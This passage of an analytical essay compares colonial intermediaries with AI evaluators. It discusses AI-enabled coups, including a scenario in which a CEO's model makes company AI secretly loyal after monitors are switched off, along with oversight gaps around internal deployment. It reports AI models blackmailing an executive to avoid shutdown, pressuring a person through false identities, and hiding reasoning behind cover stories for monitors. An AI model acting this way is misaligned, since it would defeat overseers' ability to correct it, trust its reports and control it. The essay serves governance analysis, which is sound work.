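The last safeguard conflicts with the reason for programmes like Glasswing, because each additional group with access to a dangerous model could misuse it. Admitting 200 customers would also do little to prevent a coup if they all depended on the same company and used a weaker version than its executives did. Experts working for a legislature, with a legal right to use the same model as the executives, would be a better check than another hundred banks admitted as customers.

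A leader who was close to taking power might abolish the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this but reply that no single person could remove some of them, and that many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. The second point seems right for someone who drifts towards seizing power, but it is less reassuring about someone who planned to from the start.

In the colonial cases, the people in power needed their intermediaries. Spain, for example, continued to need Tlaxcala's soldiers, which gave the Tlaxcaltecs something to bargain with. After a coup, a ruler with a loyal AI workforce could discard even the supporters who had made it possible. An official who helped in return for a high post would be trusting a promise from someone who would soon have no need to keep it, so officials would have a selfish reason to refuse as well as a moral one.

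### One scenario of a chief executive taking over

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how a takeover might happen at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In July 2027, the chief executive fears that the government is about to push him aside. He has private use of a model that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. It tells him that it could make all the company's AI secretly loyal to him if someone switched off certain monitors and gave it access to certain databases.

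He already has most of the permissions he needs. To get the rest, he tells a few submissive employees that he is secretly investigating spies. They are the last people who could stop him, and they do not know what they are agreeing to.

When the government sets up an oversight committee later that year, its members take advice from the compromised AI. OpenBrain then uses its influence to get rival projects merged into its own. The rivals' chief executives suspect a hidden loyalty and test for it with their own AI, but OpenBrain's AI is much more capable and passes. Officials attribute the remaining complaints to envy, and the rivals are in fact envious. In 1785, Laurence Sulivan's grudge against the Nawab's creditors may have led to a leak of papers that anyone could read. The rivals in this story have a similar motive but no document to leak.

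Members of the team put the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over. These figures are personal judgments, and there are no past cases to test them against. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of an AI takeover would multiply them by 0.7 to get an overall range of 1.4% to 14%. The team thinks the risk is higher if it includes small groups as well as lone executives.

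The story assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check what goals it has. AI Futures Project admits that these two assumptions are in tension. The story also assumes that the chief executive is hungry for power and that his company is well ahead of its competitors. If several companies had similar models, each could expose or resist another's attempt to take power.

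There was some competition of this kind in 2026. A security firm that Anthropic turned away could apply to OpenAI, which limited how much either company could demand in return for access. The two companies' separate discoveries about encryption also suggest that neither was far ahead in that field. But if the sources are right about the pause, one government agency got three competitors to stop the same research. Competition protects customers from a single company much better than from an official every supplier defers to. In the scenario, the government merges the rivals, which ends their independence.

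The team believes a sufficiently worried government could prevent such a takeover more easily than it could prevent AI from developing the wrong goals. It recommends requiring the AI used inside a company to obey the same published rules as the AI the company sells, which would rule out the chief executive's private model. It also recommends tamper-proof monitoring of all employees, including those at the top.

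### Countries that buy AI from abroad

Some people who worry about AI-enabled coups expect the first ones in developing countries that use frontier AI but cannot build it. A president's office or security service in such a country might need a foreign company's models to watch opponents or run the army. The company, or its home government, might want minerals, customers or diplomatic support. The two sides could help each other against the rest of the population, and the company might break no law at home. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, was about mass surveillance of Americans and did not protect people in other countries.

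Older technology provides partial precedents. The United Fruit Company, an American firm, owned vast estates in Guatemala. When the government's land reform threatened those estates, the company lobbied Washington against the government. A CIA-backed coup overthrew that government in 1954. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei denied it. Even if the report was accurate, the technicians were helping governments that already held power.

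One AI partnership fits part of the argument. In May 2025, the Emirati technology company G42 agreed to build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and the American company Oracle would operate. According to the White House, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also promised to build or pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to do more to keep American technology from reaching others. OpenAI gained money, electricity and a new base, while the UAE gained computing power that few countries could get.

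Access depends on a very small group. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, the firm building the centre. He also chairs MGX, an investment company that has put money into OpenAI, the supplier. When OpenAI launched its programme for national partnerships, it said that "democratic AI" included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The UAE does not allow political parties, and the announcement of Stargate UAE named no independent body to hold either side to that principle.

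The partnership is much weaker evidence for a coup. The ruling family was in power long before it dealt with OpenAI, so AI seems more likely to entrench it than to install someone new. The United States also kept control of the chips, since G42 needed export licences. The Commerce Department did not approve sales to G42 until November 2025, when it allowed up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, with security and reporting conditions. These conditions make G42 accountable to Washington, but not to people who live in the UAE. A comprador's bond had the same limitation, because only the foreign firm could claim on it.

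The UAE's experience is also a weak basis for conclusions about poor countries. The UAE could offer to finance data centres in America and choose among suppliers eager for its money. A minister in a country without oil wealth would have less to offer and would find it harder to reject a deal, so both the minister and the country would depend more on the supplier.

### When governments need taxpayers less

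People could lose their influence over governments without a coup or a conspiracy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states and economies serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Voting and the law also restrain leaders, but leaders have an extra reason to respect them as long as an angry population can stop working and paying taxes.

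Suppose a government raises 70 of every 100 units of revenue by taxing workers' pay and spending, and the other 30 from company profits. A strike by half the workforce might cost it 35. If AI later does most of the work, the government might raise 90 from AI companies and only 10 from workers, and the same strike would cost it 5. The strikers could still vote, but the government would lose much less by ignoring them between elections. Because it would depend on the AI companies for most of its revenue, their executives would gain the bargaining power that workers used to have.

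Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues add that the losses could reinforce one another. Companies that need fewer people could spend part of their profits to influence politics, and laws written with their help could let them replace more people. Each company and government might adopt AI for sensible reasons, such as making services cheaper or keeping up with rivals. Catching a corrupt official would then do little good, because the process could happen without corruption.

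Oil revenue has already made some governments less dependent on their taxpayers, with varying results. Many oil-rich states are autocracies, but Norway remained a democracy when its oil revenue arrived, probably because it already had strong courts, parties and a parliament. This suggests that a country could keep its government accountable after AI takes over most work if it secures the necessary rights beforehand. Winning them later would be much harder. The women of south-eastern Nigeria got rid of many warrant chiefs in 1929 because their revolt made those chiefs too much trouble to keep, but a government with automated police and little need for taxes could tolerate far more unrest.

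### If people depended on the AI itself

So far, a person has decided who benefits from the AI. An AI with aims of its own might instead choose which people to help, and those people would owe their positions to it. There is no known case of this, but there is evidence about some of what it would require.

People become attached to particular models and defend them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. They did so without any promise from the model, and there is no evidence that it organised the protest or sought to survive.

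Models have also put pressure on people. In 2025, Anthropic researchers placed models in a fictional company where an executive planned to shut them down. The models could read emails revealing that he was having an affair, and some threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 put pressure on a real person through the false identities it created, but apparently to finish a task. Neither model built a lasting following of people who relied on it for money or rank.

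The remaining evidence is hypothetical and comes from the OpenBrain scenario, in which nearly everyone ambitious comes to rely on the AI for advice, and it gives the chief executive's allies slightly better help while quietly undermining his rivals. An AI with its own aims could use the same method to serve them. An official who asked awkward questions might find that their speeches were unpersuasive and their forecasts wrong a little more often. In the earlier inequality, q, the chance that an overseer loses access for being candid, would then be high, though the overseer might never know they had lost it.

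The chief executive might not know whom he was working for either. AI Futures Project points out that an AI loyal to him would look basically identical from outside to one that was using him until it no longer needed him. He would be in the same position as Noirot was with Boubou, and an employee who received an instruction through the chief executive's AI would have as much trouble checking where it came from as the chiefs in the Futa did.

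An overseer who suspected this would need a way to check that did not involve the suspect AI. Another developer's model might work if it were nearly as capable. The rivals in the story thought of this too late, when their own AI was no longer good enough to catch OpenBrain's.

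## What the cases share and how far the comparison holds

The table compares the arrangements under which the intermediaries and overseers in the earlier cases worked. "Unknown" means the available evidence does not settle the point. Some other entries are judgments, especially where officials did not do what the law required.

| Case | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can remove | Second channel | Represented group's own check | Rival intermediaries |
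|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala's leaders | Unknown | The Crown, in privileges | The Crown, by ending privileges | Otomi painters' history | Unknown | Other native allies |
| Boubou Penda, Guinea | Noirot | The colony, plus extorted goods | Noirot, later the governor | Complaints, ignored until 1905 | None | Yes, but Noirot held them back |
| Court interpreters, Mexico City | Colonial government | Court fines, fees, extra posts | The court, royal inspectors | In law, a friend | In law, the friend | Yes, often from the same families |
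| Interpreters, Villa Alta | Magistrate; in law, councils too | Fees and trade | Magistrate, high court | Petitions to the high court | In law, council approval | Yes, often relatives |
| Governor's interpreter, Yucatán | The governor, informally | Tribute from an Indian town | The governor | Council's letter to the king | Its own interpreter | Yes |
| Teedyuscung's interpreter and clerk | Teedyuscung | Unknown | Teedyuscung | The province's minutes | Yes | Yes |
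| Paupiah, Madras | The Hollond brothers | Bribes; salary unknown | The Hollonds, until 1790 | Petitions he organised himself | None | Dubashes with less access |
| Compradors, China | The foreign firm | The firm and Chinese customers | The firm | A guarantor, for the firm only | None in the contract | Yes |
| Emirs, northern Nigeria | The governor confirmed them | Local treasury | The governor | British officers | None they could enforce | Unknown |
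| Paramount chiefs, Sierra Leone | Local elite, with official recognition | Chiefdom revenue | The government | Petitions, which officials could dismiss | Weak, through elite elections | 1 to 12 ruling families |
| Chiefs under Congo rubber companies | Often the companies | Unknown | The companies | Unknown | None known | The companies' head sentries |
| Warrant chiefs, Nigeria | British officials | Unknown | British officials | None that worked before the revolt | None in law | Unknown |
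| Indian kings | Inheritance, with British recognition | Their states' revenue | Britain | Widespread protest | Protest that could lead to removal | Relatives |
| Board of Control, Nawab's debts | Ministers | Unknown | Ministers | Leaked papers | None for Carnatic taxpayers | Company directors |
| George Clarke, New Zealand | The governor | The government | The governor | Unknown | None known | None known |
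| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic's own reports | None | A few, chosen by Anthropic |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | OpenAI | Unknown | Probably OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI's own reports | None | Four organisations |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Taxpayers | The government; companies can end access | Sometimes, people affected | Indirect, through elections | A few |
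| White House Accord auditors | The company | Probably the company | Probably the company | Unknown | None | Yes, but the company chooses |
| EU-appointed experts | European Commission | The Commission | The Commission | Unknown | Indirect, through elections | A few |
| Customers with restricted models | Anthropic, partly with the US government | Their employers | Anthropic or the US government | Weaker public versions | None | More than 200 |
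| G42's partnership with OpenAI | Probably the ruling family | Unknown | US government, through chip licences | None known | None | Unknown |

Teedyuscung was the only person in the table who could dismiss an intermediary on behalf of the people that intermediary was supposed to serve. In every other case, an official, a government or a company had this power. The warrant chiefs, the Congo chiefs, Paupiah and Boubou answered almost entirely to those above them. The auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord may too, unless the standards due in January change who can dismiss them.

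Who could remove the intermediary seems to have mattered more than who paid them. Boubou's public salary was tiny compared with what he could extort while Noirot protected him. METR's donors give it more freedom than Boubou's victims had, but they cannot restore its access to Anthropic's offices.

Most of the colonial intermediaries could not keep their conduct secret. Rauch wrote to Noirot about the goats, the Campeche council wrote to the king, and villagers in Yawbeko petitioned the government about their chief. These complaints achieved little because the person who could have punished the intermediary was protecting or relying on him. In the earlier inequality, *d* should therefore be the chance that someone discovers the overseer's silence and the person in charge acts on it. If there is a 90% chance that somebody finds out but only a 5% chance that the person in charge then acts, *d*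 is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, far below the 0.225 needed to make the overseer in that example report a fault. The person in charge would have to act on at least a quarter of discoveries for the threat of punishment to work.

Teedyuscung's clerk and the Campeche council's interpreter gave the people they served their own account of events, but no power over the officials who received it. In the Indian states, people who had no such account could still get a king removed by protesting. A public that wants reliable AI oversight needs both its own information and a way to make someone act on it.

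The table cannot show whether dependence on access has changed what an evaluator wrote, but METR has supplied some direct evidence. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR explained that any of the four companies could leave the pilot without public notice until that company approved the use of its private information. METR objected only to redactions that seemed especially important. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR attributed choices like these partly to its need for good working relationships, and stood by its conclusions.

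The omitted claims sound minor, so leaving them out is not evidence of a cover-up. But METR softened its work without anyone having to threaten it, as the inequality predicts. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

### Reasoning from historical cases

Historians have often criticised how governments use historical comparisons like this one. History & Policy (2016) points to the harm done when British leaders in the Suez crisis and American leaders in Vietnam uncritically applied the lesson of Munich, where Britain and France agreed in 1938 to let Nazi Germany annex part of Czechoslovakia. Mumford, a scholar of international relations, argues that since the start of the "War on Terror", policymakers have increasingly picked analogies to justify policies on ideological grounds. The word "comprador" has been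 used in a similar way, and people who already distrust AI companies may accept a colonial comparison too easily.

The best-known advice on using historical analogies comes from Richard Neustadt and Ernest May's *Thinking in Time* (1986). According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, they found that policy debates too often jumped straight to what to do without examining key assumptions. Open Forum's *History rhymes* concludes from their work that several analogies are usually more useful than one, and that drawing an analogy means making a claim about causes. A simple precaution is to ask what new evidence would make the analogy implausible.

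This comparison rests on the causal claim that overseers become less candid when the party they oversee, or a patron who profits from that party, can end their position and the group they represent cannot. A difference between colonial rule and AI matters if it changes how strongly this dependence affects candor or what could counteract it. The difference in subject matter, such as Boubou's dealing in goats and METR's in software, matters little.

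### A billion users and the models they cannot use

The comparison is considerably weaker for released models. More than a billion people use AI, whereas few villagers in the Futa could have questioned the French resident without going through Boubou. If an evaluator wrote that a model never gave dangerous medical advice, thousands of doctors could test the claim the same day.

Users cannot check the models that companies keep to themselves. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on some of these models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was responding to OpenAI, which had released similar data in November. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on an index that the company uses to combine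 many benchmarks. The strongest model its staff were using scored 186.3.

The 6.9-point gap is bigger than the 4.7-point improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The gap also seems to have grown, because Anthropic's internal model from August was only 1.2 points ahead of Fable 5.1, which came out that month. These comparisons are rough because they rely on Anthropic's own index and on the internal models it chose to disclose.

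For years, companies have used models internally before releasing them. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and other preparation before it released GPT-4. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that Anthropic staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April. But when AI improves faster, a delay of the same length leaves the public further behind.

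Employees may also use a less restricted version of a public model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that may be able to run code on the company's servers. A customer who sees the public version refuse a dangerous request learns little about these versions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore treats internal use, for most purposes, as something to disclose whether or not the same model is on sale.

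The gap may widen further. Of 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources told Axios about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They are unnamed, and some may want to influence the debate, but Anthropic's figures support their claim that the internal models are well ahead.

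Companies also benefit from using a model before anyone else can. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a rule that would give the public a direct check. A company could not use a model to build the next one until the public had used that model for at least 90 days. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for customers is also too dangerous to use for building the next generation of AI.

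That argument is strong if the danger is that the model itself pursues harmful aims. It is weaker if the danger comes from users, because a company can vet a few thousand employees but not millions of strangers. Patel also accepts that public versions might refuse to do advanced AI research. If they did, users could not test the ability that makes internal models most worrying, and the public would still need evaluators inside the company. But a billion users can check much of what evaluators write about released models, so the evaluators can concentrate on unreleased ones.

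### AI as a second channel

AI can also do some of an intermediary's work. Camille Guy learned that his interpreter was falsifying testimony only when a servant spoke up. With a translation program, he could have discovered it himself. A legislator with no technical staff can now ask a model to explain a long risk report and look for conclusions that the report's evidence does not support. This weakens the comparison, because the legislator depends less on an expert's summary.

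But the model can work only with the information the legislator has, so it could not have found the private estimate that METR compared with Anthropic's public statement. And if the legislator uses Claude to examine a report by Anthropic, the second channel comes from the company under scrutiny. Claude's answer may be fair, but the legislator cannot confirm that by asking Claude again. Paupiah's petitions had the same weakness, since they looked independent of the man who had organised them.

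A better check would use models from several developers, including at least one open-weight model. Such a model's parameters are public, so a parliament could run it on its own computers, and the developer could not change or withdraw that copy. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking and related skills.

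Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its released ones, so an open-weight checker would probably be more than four months behind an unreleased model it was helping to assess. A weaker model may still spot a missing test or a badly designed survey, but it would have more trouble with a model that was trying to mislead it. According to Mills's sources, some advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for human monitors.

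In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A government that encouraged open-weight models as a check on AI companies would also make such attacks easier. It could reduce that risk by giving a public inspectorate a secure copy of a closed model and legally guaranteeing that the developer could not alter it.

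### Competition and domestic law

Competition weakens the comparison in one respect. According to Epoch AI data reported by The Decoder, the lead among AI models changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Noirot was the only French resident in the Futa, but an evaluator who falls out with one AI company may be able to work with another that is just as advanced. On the other hand, an evaluator's knowledge of a particular model goes out of date quickly, and an evaluator who needs new access every few months gives companies more opportunities to refuse it.

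Rivals can also expose weaknesses in each other's claims. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace their work using limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards it for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan objected that this measure doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

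OpenAI's models illustrate the objection. 机器之心's article gives GPT-4.5's loss as 0.876 and o3's as 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4.5 only 137. A limit forbidding losses below 0.89 would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in which limits its competitors adopt, but anyone can check this reasoning from the numbers. The exchange also led Anthropic to publish its own loss figures, which AI companies rarely do.

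Domestic law makes only a limited difference. Spain had fourteen laws about interpreters, and a court eventually convicted Paupiah, but a law helps only if it covers what the powerful party is doing and someone is willing to enforce it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examined four regulatory frameworks and found gaps in all of them that might let internal use escape oversight. One common gap was unclear rules about whether using a model inside the company triggered any duties. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company might only ever use a model internally.

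Some American laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, identify frontier models partly by whether their training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, many of them far less, even though some were the most capable models of their time. A law written for the most capable models may therefore miss some of them, and lawmakers had to learn how many from a company they regulate. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵.

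Citizens of a democracy can at least press their representatives to close such gaps. Taxpayers in the Carnatic had no vote in the Parliament that let the Nawab's creditors collect from them. Brazilians and Zambians who use an American model have no vote in Congress either, so the colonial comparison fits them better than it fits Americans. Their remedy would have to include oversight by their own governments or an international body, with a right of access that did not depend on the US government's goodwill.

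### Experts who depend on access

The people who know most about frontier models usually learned it from the companies. This strengthens the worry about divided loyalty, but it also makes simply excluding them a poor remedy. For example, commissioners needed access to the records to identify the forged bonds among the Nawab's debts.

Insiders may know less than outsiders think. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, notes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that ChatGPT's success surprised even people who had worked on it. The group thinks knowledge of algorithms and model design has historically been the least important kind of inside knowledge, partly because open-weight models were not far behind.

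Kaplan's account of 2026 suggests the opposite. He says better algorithms now produce most of the growth in capability. Estimates of algorithmic progress were among the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. Redwood's examples date from 2022 and 2024, so both accounts may be right about their own periods. If so, insiders' silence may now withhold more from the public than it did then.

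It would be sensible for experts who depend on access to explain the evidence and for people without such ties to decide what to do about it. Anthropic has begun to widen the group of experts. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and promises evaluators from several organisations. Besides METR and Accenture, Anthropic was working in October with SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Unreleased AI models had hacked Hugging Face earlier in the year. Its staff would therefore have their own reason to ask hard questions, though Anthropic would still choose whether to invite them back.

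### Conquest and racial hierarchy

The most serious objection to the comparison is that colonial intermediaries worked under governments that had taken power by force and treated most of their subjects as racially inferior. Boubou died in a colonial prison, and the rubber companies killed chiefs who refused to cooperate, whereas an evaluator who angers Anthropic may lose an interesting job. Where intermediaries kept quiet for fear of violence, we can learn very little from their silence about what an evaluator in London or California will do.

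Dependence can also distort oversight without conquest. Environmental auditors in Gujarat worked in an independent democracy, and nobody threatened to imprison them for reporting honest readings. Their reports were still nearly worthless until researchers changed how plants got their auditors and how the auditors were paid. In Britain, the ministers who approved the Nawab's debts had nothing to fear from the creditors except losing some political support.

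Colonial rule probably explains much of the scale of the abuse and why the victims had so few remedies. A newspaper could dismiss African witnesses as "easy to influence", and women in south-eastern Nigeria risked being shot to remove their chiefs. The comparison gives no reason to expect similar abuse from an AI evaluator, and calling one a comprador would be unfair without evidence of what that person had done. People who can vote, sue and publish have an easier remedy, because they can demand by law what Teedyuscung had to win in negotiations to end a war.

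### Which cases leave records

The archive may make cheating look more common than it was, because an interpreter who stole cattle could leave several boxes of records, while one who translated honestly for thirty years might appear only on the payroll. Suppose 100 of 1,000 interpreters cheated, and that a detailed file survives for 30% of the cheats but only 2% of the honest ones. A historian would find 30 files on cheats and 18 on honest interpreters, so more than 60% of the well-documented interpreters would have cheated, although only 10% of all interpreters did. Some of the most successful cheats would also be missing from the files, because nobody caught them.

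Cases like Boubou's and Paupiah's can therefore show how an intermediary escaped punishment, but not how often intermediaries deserved it. The choice of cases adds to the bias, because someone looking for divided loyalties tends to pick careers that drew complaints. The studies of Sierra Leone, the Congo, India and Gujarat are better evidence of how much the arrangements matter in general, because the researchers compared whole groups of places or industrial plants and did not start from scandals.

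Colonial archives may make intermediaries look more dishonest than they were, but the published record on AI may have the opposite bias and make AI companies look more willing to accept criticism than they are. Any company could have left METR's pilot without public notice, so if a fifth company had done so, outsiders would probably not know. An evaluator that agreed to keep all its findings confidential would leave no public report to compare with METR's.

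Better evidence could weaken the comparison. For example, researchers could plant known faults in test models and have two groups of evaluators inspect them, only one of which depends on the developer for future work. If both groups reported the same share of the faults, dependence on access would matter much less than the colonial cases suggest. The developer's staff would have to believe the faults were real, because otherwise the evaluators might guess that the staff wouldn't mind an honest report.

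A simpler test is to count how often evaluators keep their access after critical reports. In the earlier example, an overseer would report a fault if the chance of losing access for it was 25% or less. If the true chance were 25%, eleven renewals in a row would happen only about 4% of the time (0.75¹¹ ≈ 0.04), so eleven would be fairly good evidence of a lower risk. Evaluators would have to publish every refusal as well as every renewal. METR's critical review in May, followed by wider access to Anthropic in October, counts as one renewal.
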